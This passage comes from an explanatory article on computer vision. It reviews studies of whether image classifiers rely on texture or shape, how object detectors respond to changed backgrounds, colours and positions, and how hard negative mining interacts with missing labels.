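|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
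| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP (transformer, trained with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. People were also most affected by the loss of local shape, though much less than the network was. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

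The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained without local shape. A ViT did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, so the transformer architecture gave no particular advantage. CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from that of a much larger and more varied dataset.

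### How much did the alterations remove?

The gap between 80% and 28% isn't decisive, because the two alterations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that, on ImageNet pictures, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail that they count as texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the edge structure that they count as shape. A network might lose much more accuracy if the filter removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removed shape.

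Shuffling also adds seams. To check their effect, the researchers copied the seams of a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the pieces shuffled. So disrupting shape matters, but the seams cause a good part of the loss. Modern training may help partly because it uses similar alterations, such as erasing rectangles or pasting in pieces of other pictures. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that texture and shape can't be fully separated and that brief exposures and 16 categories don't capture everything human vision can do.

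Using 16 broad categories also makes texture look less important. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average ResNet-50 result was 62% with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but the 38% loss from reduced texture is not small. Zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls were among the exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape. This fits the earlier finding that a network can recognise most zebras from a few spatial frequencies.

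Some of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. The Tübingen team define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts. They note that such a texture can contain local shapes, and they contrast it with *global* shape. Burgert and colleagues reserve "texture" for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, so by their definition the outline of one bottle in that crowd is local shape. A network that recognises cats by their ears and eyes, wherever these appear, could be evidence for either side.

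### Can anyone recognise the conflict images?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the Tübingen images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time, but the texture only 42%. Some images have a clear shape and a vague texture, while in others the texture hides the shape. A network's choice may therefore depend on which cue remained clear after the style transfer rather than on any general bias.

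The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either shape or texture. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly recognises anything. Shape bias can also rise without the network getting better at using shape. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained with random crops gave 11.7% shape answers and 48.4% texture answers, for a shape bias of 19.5%. If a change in training halved the texture answers and left the shape answers the same, the bias would rise to about 33%.

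Measured shape bias also depends on which labels the network may choose from. Averaged over many convolutional networks, the top answer among all 1,000 ImageNet labels matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice to the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full set of labels and 40% with the restricted set.

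Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture cues separately. Ten of its categories are ones people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten are ones they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct label, so second place earns 0.5. Shape sensitivity is the average score over the shape images, and texture sensitivity is the average over the texture images. *Texture preference* is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

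Reporting sensitivity to shape and texture separately is a clear improvement. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those that used both cues well tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. Under the old score, adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image, appeared to push networks strongly towards shape. In the new test, it did not improve their use of either cue.

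The 0.49 figure is less reliable because it depends on the 20 chosen categories. With less distinctive categories, the preference scores became mixed. The images also don't put shape and texture in conflict, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which one it would follow. Kim and colleagues validated the test by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape raise the shape score, and they fault the tests of Tartaglini and Burgert for failing this check. But the check assumes that those methods do teach networks to use shape.

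### Does stylised training teach whole shapes?

Doshi and colleagues tested this with *visual anagrams*. An image generator produced 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only adds up local evidence should not be able to tell them apart. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

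| Model | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 77.8% |

Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training and of a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer. Maps of the image regions that influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images still highlighted small fragments rather than the whole object. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture and still recognise an animal by an ear or a paw. This also weakens the assumption behind Kim and colleagues' validation, at least for global shape.

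The two ViT-B/16 models in the table have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet one scored more than three times as high as the other. Training must account for much of that difference. Architecture may matter too, since all the best models were transformers, and their performance seems to depend on long-range connections. DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches at most two steps away. Blocking the nearby patches instead had little effect.

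The test is also limited, because its pictures are synthetic paintings and each of its 72 pairs accounts for 1.4 points of the score. Still, the score appears to be relevant beyond this test. Across the 86 models, it had a correlation of 0.76 with a measure of how far a model relies on the object rather than the background. Shape bias had a correlation of only 0.32 with the same measure.

### Other kinds of images

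All these tests use photographs or pictures of everyday things. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images, using the same basic augmentations throughout. They then suppressed one cue at a time, as before.

| Field | Main reliance | Exceptions and other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Local shape | Networks trained from scratch used colour and texture more than pretrained ones |
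| Medical images | Colour | Chest X-rays have no colour; texture mattered for tissue samples and blood cells |
| Aerial and satellite images | Texture | Colour also mattered; local shape mattered less than in photographs |

This is roughly what we would expect, given the categories. Doctors use colour to judge skin and stained tissue, and farmland is recognisable by its surface rather than its outline. Relying on texture is a shortcut only if texture stands in for something else that the labels are meant to record.

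On satellite images, networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20% less accuracy without texture or colour than those trained from scratch.

### Texture and shape in segmentation

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, extended the question to *segmentation*, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel. They make two versions of each picture. For the shape version, a process called edge-enhancing diffusion spreads colours along edges but hardly across them, until the surfaces are smooth. For the texture version, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the same picture. If a network scores Q_S on the shape version and Q_T on the texture version, its shape bias is

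(Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

where s and t are the average scores of all the networks tested. A result of 0.5 therefore means that a network has the same balance as the average network, not that it uses both cues equally.

On ordinary classification, Heinert and colleagues' results are very different from those of Burgert and colleagues. A ResNet-101 kept about 33% of its accuracy on the shape version and 86% on the texture version, whereas Burgert's basic ResNet-50 kept 80% with reduced texture and 28% with shuffled pieces of about the same size. The networks, pictures and scoring all differed, but how the pictures were altered probably explains much of the reversal. Heinert's diffusion ran for over 16,000 steps and removed far more than a light filter does. The shape of the shuffled pieces also matters. In another of Heinert and colleagues' comparisons, networks averaged 69% on shuffled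 squares and 34% on shuffled diamonds of similar size.

Their ranking of 43 classifiers agrees closely with the Tübingen test (rank correlation about 0.9) and again puts most older convolutional networks on the texture side. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they compared five ways of extracting texture and the one used for this ranking agreed best with the older test. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.56, on the shape side and slightly ahead of a standard vision transformer at 0.53.

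For segmentation they tested 23 networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and ADE20k, which covers many indoor and outdoor scenes. The scores below are the mean IoU between predicted and labelled areas, multiplied by 100. The two Mask2Former models differ in the network that extracts the features:

| Network | Cityscapes: original | Shape version | Texture version | ADE20k: original | Shape version | Texture version |
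|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 | 80 | 18 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 11 |
| Mask2Former with ResNet-101 | 81 | 21 | 32 | 47 | 21 | 10 |
| Mask2Former with Swin | 84 | 40 | 42 | 53 | 31 | 16 |

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the networks with a ResNet did better with texture alone than with shape alone, while on ADE20k they did better with shape alone. Replacing the ResNet with a Swin transformer improved the scores for both cues on both datasets. It raised the shape bias on Cityscapes from 0.48 to 0.57, but left it about the same on ADE20k (0.52 and 0.50). On Cityscapes, every network lost at least half of its score when either cue was removed, so none could do the task well with shape or texture alone.

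### Preference and dependence

The cue-conflict result still describes what networks do when shape and texture disagree, but the inference that texture bias is a fixed property of convolutional networks has not held up. A ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22% or 81% depending on its training images, and keeps 28% or 62% of its accuracy without local shape depending on its training recipe. Researchers have responded by using several tests together. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, reports cue-conflict scores for nine versions of ResNet-34 alongside tests with shuffled and rotated patches.

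A detector that prefers texture makes different mistakes from one that depends on it. A leopard-print sofa is a natural cue-conflict image, and a detector that prefers texture may falsely detect a leopard there even if it could recognise leopards without their spots. A black leopard is closer to a suppression test, since its spots are barely visible, and a detector that depends on spots will miss it. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other, and a high shape-bias score on whole pictures doesn't guarantee passing either.

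## What happens to box detectors when colour, background or position changes?

Unlike an image label, a hand-drawn box marks where the object is. The earlier examples of pooling and receptive fields suggest that training with boxes should make a detector rely less on the background, though not eliminate that reliance, and should do little to reduce its reliance on the object's own texture or colour. Experiments that change the background, position or colour can test this.

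### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at many positions into a photograph of a living room. They ran a Faster R-CNN on each version. The detector found the elephant at some positions, missed it at others, and reported it as a chair at one. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and change a chair's label to "couch".

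To see how common such effects are, the researchers slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. The average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered something. Where it covered nothing, the overlap fell below 0.5 at only 4.5% of positions, so large effects at a distance exist but are uncommon. Small effects are more frequent, with the overlap falling below 0.99 at 22.4% of those positions.

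In one of their examples, the background affected how YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector, labelled a partly hidden cat. The detector first labelled it "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pasting creates abrupt edges, which rarely occur in photographs. Some of the distant effects may also come from the step that deletes duplicate boxes, since a box that would have been deleted can remain when a neighbouring one disappears. The experiment shows that detections depend on surroundings, but not that the detector had learned any particular proxy.

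### The same animals in new places

Camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes, offer a test without pasting. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and a network could learn that a certain bush goes with bobcats. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on ten sites, then tested them on other days at those sites and at nine new ones:

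| Task | Measure | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal from the whole image | Error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Name the animal from a crop of its box | Error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Draw boxes (Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101) | mAP | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Draw boxes (Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet) | mAP | 77.6 | 71.4 |

Cropping halved the gap between familiar and new sites, from 22 percentage points to 11, as we would expect if the classifier had been using the surroundings. But the error on crops was still more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones. Crops contain some background, and sites also differ in lighting, camera type and the angle from which animals appear, so the remaining gap has several possible causes. More training images from the same sites barely reduced it. Using all of them instead of a quarter raised accuracy on crops from new sites only from 80.6%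 to 83.4%.

The box detectors lost much less, about 6 or 7 points. Beery and colleagues counted a box as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box was at least 0.5, so the score mainly measures finding animals, which seems to transfer better than naming them. The loss almost vanished when they took the most confident detection from each burst of one to five images, with the first detector scoring 84.8 at familiar sites and 84.1 at new ones. New sites therefore seem to have lowered scores mostly on difficult frames, where the animal was dark, blurred or partly hidden, and another frame in the burst was often easier.

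More recent results, however, show that some detectors miss many animals at new sites. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) tested several models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, all from sites absent from the training data. Two YOLO detectors trained on regional images found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures. MegaDetector, which distinguishes only animals, people and vehicles and was trained on millions of images from many projects, missed the animal in 1.6%.

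The version of MegaDetector tested was a YOLOv10, like one of the regional detectors, so its architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. It was trained on far more varied data, had a simpler task, and used larger input images (though larger inputs made the regional YOLOv10 slightly worse on a subset). The miss rates were measured only at new sites, so they do not show how many of these animals the regional detectors would have missed at familiar ones.

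In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using a general animal detector to find the animals and a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled images to identify them.

### Changing only the background

A new site changes many things at once. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tried to change the surroundings while leaving the object alone. They tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer-based designs. Their published dataset contains 131,885 images made from 4,952 COCO photographs, in which they moved, turned or resized an object or replaced the background with an artificial pattern. (About 24,000 of these are unmodified originals, included for comparison.)

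The experiment with natural backgrounds is separate from that dataset. For 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object, the researchers cut out the object and pasted it onto 30 different scenes, chosen to range from unlikely to typical surroundings for it. They measured how well an object o fits a type of scene p by *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[ P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p)) ] / −log₂ P(o, p)

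Here P(o, p) is the share of images that show both the object and this type of scene. The score is 0 if object and scene occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Suppose 5% of all images contain a cow, 1% show a pasture, and 0.4% show both. If cows and pastures were independent, 0.05% would show both, so the ratio is 8, and the score is 3 / 7.97, or about 0.38. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares by running a detector over 1.8 million pictures of scenes. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

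On the new backgrounds, all five detectors missed many more objects. The table gives changes relative to the original photographs:

| Detector | Missed detections | False detections | All predictions | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | −19% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | −13% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | −11% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | −22% |
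| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | −36% | −7% |

The effect would look much smaller if measured by AP alone. The percentage increases in misses are large partly because the detectors missed few objects to begin with. For example, if a detector went from missing 5% of objects to missing 16%, its misses would rise by 220%. When the researchers used photographs with several objects and measured the effect on one of them, misses rose by between 24% and 72%.

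The fall in false detections should be interpreted more cautiously. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds with no detectable objects, so that any detection would have to come from the pasted object. An ordinary COCO photograph often contains other things a detector might report, and removing them lowers the number of false detections even if the detector behaves as before.

### Do the boxes fail to form?

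A miss can occur because the detector gives the right box too little confidence, or because it produces no suitable box at all. To separate these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a *candidate* if some output box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and had a confidence of at least 0.01. They sorted the backgrounds into five groups by compatibility:

| Compatibility (NPMI) | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in confidence where one remained |
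|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Candidates disappeared, while the confidence of those that remained hardly changed. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the lost objects. The researchers conclude that an unfamiliar context mainly prevents candidates from forming.

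The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the misses. The candidates are boxes in the detector's final output, not its internal proposals. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) distinguishes several ways a detector can miss an object. In one, it proposes good regions but classifies them all as background, which in this test could look the same as a missing proposal. The confidence comparison also includes only objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. If the new background eliminates the weakest candidates, the average confidence of the rest can stay the same even though context lowers confidence in general.

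Detectors did best when object and scene occurred together about as often as chance predicts, or slightly less, and did worse when compatibility was much higher or lower. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detection in typical scenes depends on a particular scale, lighting and arrangement, which a pasted object doesn't match. The selection of backgrounds may also contribute, since kitchens without any detectable objects are unusual.

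The same pattern appeared in unaltered COCO photographs, where a scene classifier scored the compatibility of 36,335 pairs of objects and scenes. Performance was again best for pairs in the middle fifth. For the least compatible pairs, AP was 23–35% lower than in that fifth, and there were 29–66% more misses. For the most compatible pairs, AP was 6–14% lower, with 8–23% more misses. Pasting cannot have caused these differences, but each group contains different objects, so some of the difference may come from the objects' size or category rather than the scene.

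### What cutting and pasting could contribute

An object pasted from one photograph into another may have a halo of old background, light from the wrong direction or a different sharpness from its surroundings. Zlotnikov and colleagues trimmed and softened the object's edges, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% and blurred it slightly. They also repeated the experiment with five levels of blending, from plain copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but performance depended on compatibility in much the same way at every level.

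Replacing the background with a plain colour removes all context, yet it raised misses by only 13% on average, and YOLO26 missed slightly fewer objects than before. Smooth colour gradients raised misses by 20%, blotchy noise by 32%, and natural backgrounds, tested on the same 4,952 photographs, by 46%. The plain-colour test also involved cutting out the objects, so cutting alone probably does not account for most of the increase on natural backgrounds. Objects seem to be harder to detect on a busy or unsuitable background than on a plain one.

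This does not rule out camouflage or artefacts that depend on the new scene, such as mismatched light and perspective. A more decisive control would paste each cut-out object back into its own photograph with the same blending. Any extra misses there would come from the procedure, and the remaining misses in the new scene could be attributed to that scene.

### Moving, turning and resizing an object

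Zlotnikov and colleagues also altered one object within its original photograph and filled the gap it left with generated background. The averages below cover the altered objects only:

| Change | Missed detections | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Moved elsewhere | +16% | −6% |
| Turned | +94% | −43% |
| Made smaller | +106% | −19% |
| Made larger | −9% | +5% |

Moving an object did the least harm of the first three changes. Convolutional networks can learn to use position, as the red-and-green test showed, but COCO objects appear in so many places that position is a poor guide to their category. A detector trained on images from fixed cameras might rely on position more.

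Rotating an object had a much larger effect. The background stayed the same, so losing it cannot be the main reason. Most objects in photographs are upright, and few training images show an upside-down bus, for example. A detector can therefore learn features that work only for upright objects, even though rotation doesn't change an object's category. Shrinking an object removes detail, so some of the misses on smaller objects would occur even if the detector used only the intended features.

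### Training on altered images

If ordinary photographs rarely show objects outside their usual surroundings, training on altered ones might help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 altered ones. When the altered images had replaced backgrounds, misses on 990 ordinary test photographs fell from 0.123 to 0.101 per image, and the reported AP rose from 0.877 to 0.899. Blotchy noise raised AP slightly more, to 0.904.

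These AP figures may actually be recall. For all nine versions of the detector, AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1, as they would if the reported figure were recall on one object per image. False detections do not lower recall, and the version trained with new backgrounds made 36% more predictions, so part of its gain may come from reporting more boxes at the same threshold.

On test images with replaced backgrounds, the improvement was small. The ratio of AP on these images to AP on ordinary ones, where 1 means no loss, rose from 0.346 to 0.385. The ratio was 0.93 for the YOLO26 in the main experiment, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the detector's training.

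Training with new backgrounds raised the average ratio on four other kinds of change from 0.872 to 0.880, a gain of less than one percentage point. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a gain of 11.3 points, but they compare the retrained detector's average over those four with the ordinary detector's average over five, including the difficult background test. Adding turned objects to the training set had a clearer but narrower benefit, raising the ratio on turned objects from 0.594 to 0.823.

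### Colour inside the box

None of these changes alters the object's colour, which a box cannot separate from its shape. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, tested colour with buses and trucks, both of which are often white in driving datasets. They cropped the images to the relevant area, discarded those with many other objects, and made four training sets in which 75%, 80%, 85% or 90% of trucks were white. They aimed to link white with trucks rather than buses, although their description of the bus colours is ambiguous.

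As the share of white trucks rose from 75% to 90%, accuracy for trucks improved by 4.2% on test images with the same bias, but mAP for trucks fell by 21% on the original test images. Testing only on the biased images would have hidden this drop. In a separate street-scene example, several detectors labelled a white bus "Truck".

Li and colleagues use this short experiment to motivate a new training method, and they do not specify which detector they used. Their standard model is a transformer-based detector with a frozen pretrained backbone, so the result may be weak evidence about convolutional networks. The biased sets also contain fewer trucks of other colours, and some of the fall may come from this lack of variety rather than from a learned colour shortcut. Both explanations depend on the shortage of trucks in other colours, which better boxes would not have corrected.

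### When the objects look different too

COCO-O, a set of 6,782 images from the web, tests a broader change. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected pictures of COCO's 80 categories as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects, as well as in bad weather. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 scored 37.4 on ordinary COCO images and 16.4 on these, a fall of about 56%:

| Images | mAP |
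|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO | 37.4 |
| Bad weather | 25.1 |
| Paintings | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects | 16.3 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 |
| Sketches | 9.8 |

The detector did worst on sketches and tattoos, which often lack colour and texture. This is consistent with relying on both, but sketches also have less detail and different backgrounds, and tattoos bend with the skin, so the test cannot isolate any one proxy. For example, the five detectors in *ContextShift* all lost about half their score on COCO-O, but their increase in misses on new backgrounds ranged from 24% to 72% in photographs with several objects.

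Mao and colleagues separated robustness from general quality by fitting a line to the scores of eleven classic detectors. Each extra point on COCO went with about 0.45 extra points on COCO-O, so a detector's *effective robustness* is its COCO-O score minus 0.45 times its COCO score. Changing the parts of Faster R-CNN that combine features and draw boxes had little effect on this measure, but replacing its ResNet-50 backbone with a transformer raised it from −0.4 to 4.3. Repainting the training images in other styles raised it to 4.1 but lowered the ordinary COCO score by 0.7 points. Randomly changing the colours of training images barely helped YOLOX, a one-stage detector.

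Much larger models have since closed the gap. *DINOv3* (2025) reports about 66 on both COCO and COCO-O for a detector built on a frozen network with 7 billion parameters, which is strong evidence that the drop can be avoided. But as Mao and colleagues warned about earlier large models, extensive pretraining may include many sketches and cartoons, and such images would then no longer be out of distribution.

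### Why a lost background leads to misses

Even if a detector has learned that empty pasture is not a cow, the background can still tip the balance when the object itself provides weak evidence. Suppose a detector adds up evidence and converts the total into a confidence with the logistic function used in logistic regression. It starts at −3, because most regions contain nothing. Pasture adds 1.5, a distant cow adds 1, and a nearby cow adds 4:

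| Region | Total evidence | Confidence | Reported at a threshold of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cow on pasture | −0.5 | 0.38 | yes |
| Distant cow on a beach | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| Nearby cow on a beach | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| Pasture without a cow | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |

The detector handles the nearby cow and the empty pasture correctly, so most tests would not reveal that it uses the pasture. It fails only on the distant cow, where it reports nothing. A classifier that must choose one of 15 animals cannot report nothing, so it names the wrong animal when it loses the same evidence. This would explain why new sites hurt performance so little when Beery and colleagues could use the clearest frame of a burst.

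A misleading colour has a different effect because it adds evidence for another category. White paint on a bus makes it look like a truck rather than background, so the detector is likely to place the box well but give it the wrong label. A misleading texture on the object also fills the box and should have the same effect.

The example also shows how a miss could turn into a false detection. If pasture added 2 instead of 1.5, the empty field would reach a confidence of 0.27 and the detector would report a cow. The weight given to pasture depends on how many empty fields the training set contains and how often the loss function counts them.

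## What do negative examples teach, and what happens on images with no target?

In the cow example, only negative examples that contain pasture can directly lower the detector's weight on pasture. As in the earlier gradient calculation, each example changes a weight in proportion to the product of the feature's strength and 1 minus the probability given to the correct label. In a picture of a road with no pasture, the pasture feature's strength is zero, so the pasture weight doesn't change, no matter how many such pictures are used.

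Suppose a training set has 100 cows on pasture, and the detector gives them an average confidence of 0.9. Together they push the pasture weight up by 100 × 0.1 = 10. An empty field with a confidence of 0.27 pushes it down by 0.27, so it takes about 37 empty fields to stop the weight from rising. Without any, it keeps growing, though more and more slowly. (The features of a deep network share weights, so a road can have some indirect effect on pasture, but nothing ensures that this effect goes in the right direction.)

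A box detector gets some of the necessary contrasts from its positive images, because the grass beside a cow counts as a negative region. Those images don't provide a contrast for the leopard's spots, which lie inside the box.

### Mining for hard negatives

Most negatives teach a detector very little, since it soon rejects plain sky or road with high confidence. *Hard negative mining* looks for the negatives that the detector still gets wrong and trains on those. An early version comes from Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1995), in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, adopted it for a neural network that examined windows of 20 by 20 pixels:

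1. Make 1,000 "non-faces" out of random pixels.
2. Train the network to output 1 for faces and −1 for non-faces.
3. Run it on a picture of scenery without any faces, and collect the windows that it takes for faces.
4. Add up to 250 of these windows, chosen at random, to the negatives, and go back to step 2.

Their 120 scenery pictures contained about 146 million windows, but a typical training run used only 8,000, or one in 18,000. One of the resulting networks found 92.9% of the faces in a test set, with 353 false detections among 9.7 million windows. It relied most on the eyes, then on the nose and mouth. The final system also detected some hand-drawn faces. It had trained on none, so neither its positive examples nor its scenery had determined whether a drawing should count as a face.

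*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) reports that this method later became standard for support vector machines, the classifiers that many detectors used before networks took over the whole task. For these classifiers, a form of mining has been proven to reach the same solution as training on the entire dataset. Fast R-CNN and its successors dropped the method because a deep network needs hundreds of thousands of small updates, and stopping repeatedly to search many images for mistakes would take too long. These detectors instead picked negatives at random. In some cases they picked only from regions that slightly overlapped a labelled object, which left out difficult background elsewhere in the picture.

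Online hard example mining does the search within each update:

1. Take one or two training images and compute their feature maps.
2. Compute the current loss for every candidate region, of which there are thousands per image.
3. Sort the regions by loss, and where several overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest loss.
4. Update the network using only the regions at the top of the list.

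Checking every region adds little computation, because most of it goes into the feature map that all the regions share. The procedure also needs no fixed ratio of positives to negatives. If a category is neglected during training, its loss rises until its regions reach the top of the list.

### Look-alikes outside the pool

Hard negative mining can correct a proxy that nobody has thought of, because it selects regions by their loss, whatever the cause of the error. If one training picture shows a leopard-print sofa and the detector reports a leopard there, that region ranks first for selection, whereas random sampling could easily miss it.

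But the search can find a leopard-print sofa only if the pool contains one. Suppose that one picture in 100,000 shows leopard-print furniture. A random pool of 120 pictures then has a 0.1% chance of including any, and a pool of 118,000, the size of COCO's training set, has a 69% chance. If the pool has none, the detector's highest losses come from other things, and repeating the search only finds more of those. Even the proof for support vector machines guarantees only the best solution for the given dataset.

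Unlabelled video can enlarge the pool. Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, ran a trained detector on video and looked for detections in one frame that had no match in the frames before or after. Real objects rarely vanish like this, so such detections are probably false. Retraining on them often significantly improved the detection of faces, pedestrians and other objects. This should work well for errors that depend on a brief blur or an unlucky angle, but a proxy can cause errors that persist much longer. A detector that relies on spots would probably report the sofa in frame after frame, so the method would not flag it.

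### Real objects punished as background

Mining has the opposite problem when the labels are incomplete. Training treats any region without a label as background, even if it contains an object the labellers missed. If the detector recognises the object, its loss on that region is high, so mining selects the region as a hard negative.

Such omissions are common. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that 17% of the objects in COCO have no label, and that only 43% of the objects in Open Images, a much larger collection, are labelled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked samples from four standard benchmarks and also found clear omissions in the original labels.

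To measure the harm, Wu, Bodla and colleagues deleted some of the boxes from PASCAL VOC and trained a Faster R-CNN on the rest. In a comparison run, they kept the unlabelled objects out of training altogether, so that these could not act as false negatives:

| Boxes deleted | mAP, missing objects treated as background | mAP, missing objects left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | – |
| 30% | 76.8 | 79.3 |
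| 40% | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 74.5 |

With 30% of the boxes missing, mAP fell by 4.5 points, about 2 from having fewer positives and 2.5 from objects wrongly treated as negatives. The drop is small partly because AP depends mainly on ranking, and the detector still ranked real objects above the background even though it became less confident about them. At a fixed confidence threshold, it would miss many of these objects.

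A detector for the nests of wild bees and wasps shows how large this hidden effect can be. In *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps*, Liu, Fornoff and colleagues (2026) saved an estimated 110 hours by labelling at most 300 examples of each common class and leaving the rest unlabelled. A standard YOLOv8 reached an AP of 63% on the common classes, but at a confidence threshold of 0.5 it found only 7% of the objects. They then changed the loss to ignore any confident detection of a common class outside the labelled boxes. Recall rose to 47%, but AP rose by only 3 points.

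This repair can protect a proxy. A confident detection outside the labelled boxes may be an object that the labellers missed, but it may also be a look-alike, and ignoring it removes the strongest evidence against the proxy. The solution that Wu, Bodla and colleagues chose involves a milder form of the same trade-off. They weight each negative region by its overlap o with the nearest labelled object:

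weight = 0.25 + 0.75 · exp(−50 · exp(−20 · o))

A region that touches no labelled object has a weight of 0.25, so a sofa across the room from any labelled object counts a quarter as much as it otherwise would. The weight rises to about 0.55 at an overlap of 0.2 and about 0.91 at 0.3. With 30% of the boxes missing, this weighting raised mAP from 76.8 to 78.2, while leaving out distant regions entirely lowered it to 74.7. Wu, Bodla and colleagues give the example of a bottle that resembles a pedestrian, which would never be used in training if distant regions were left out.

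### A tractor in a picture of a dog

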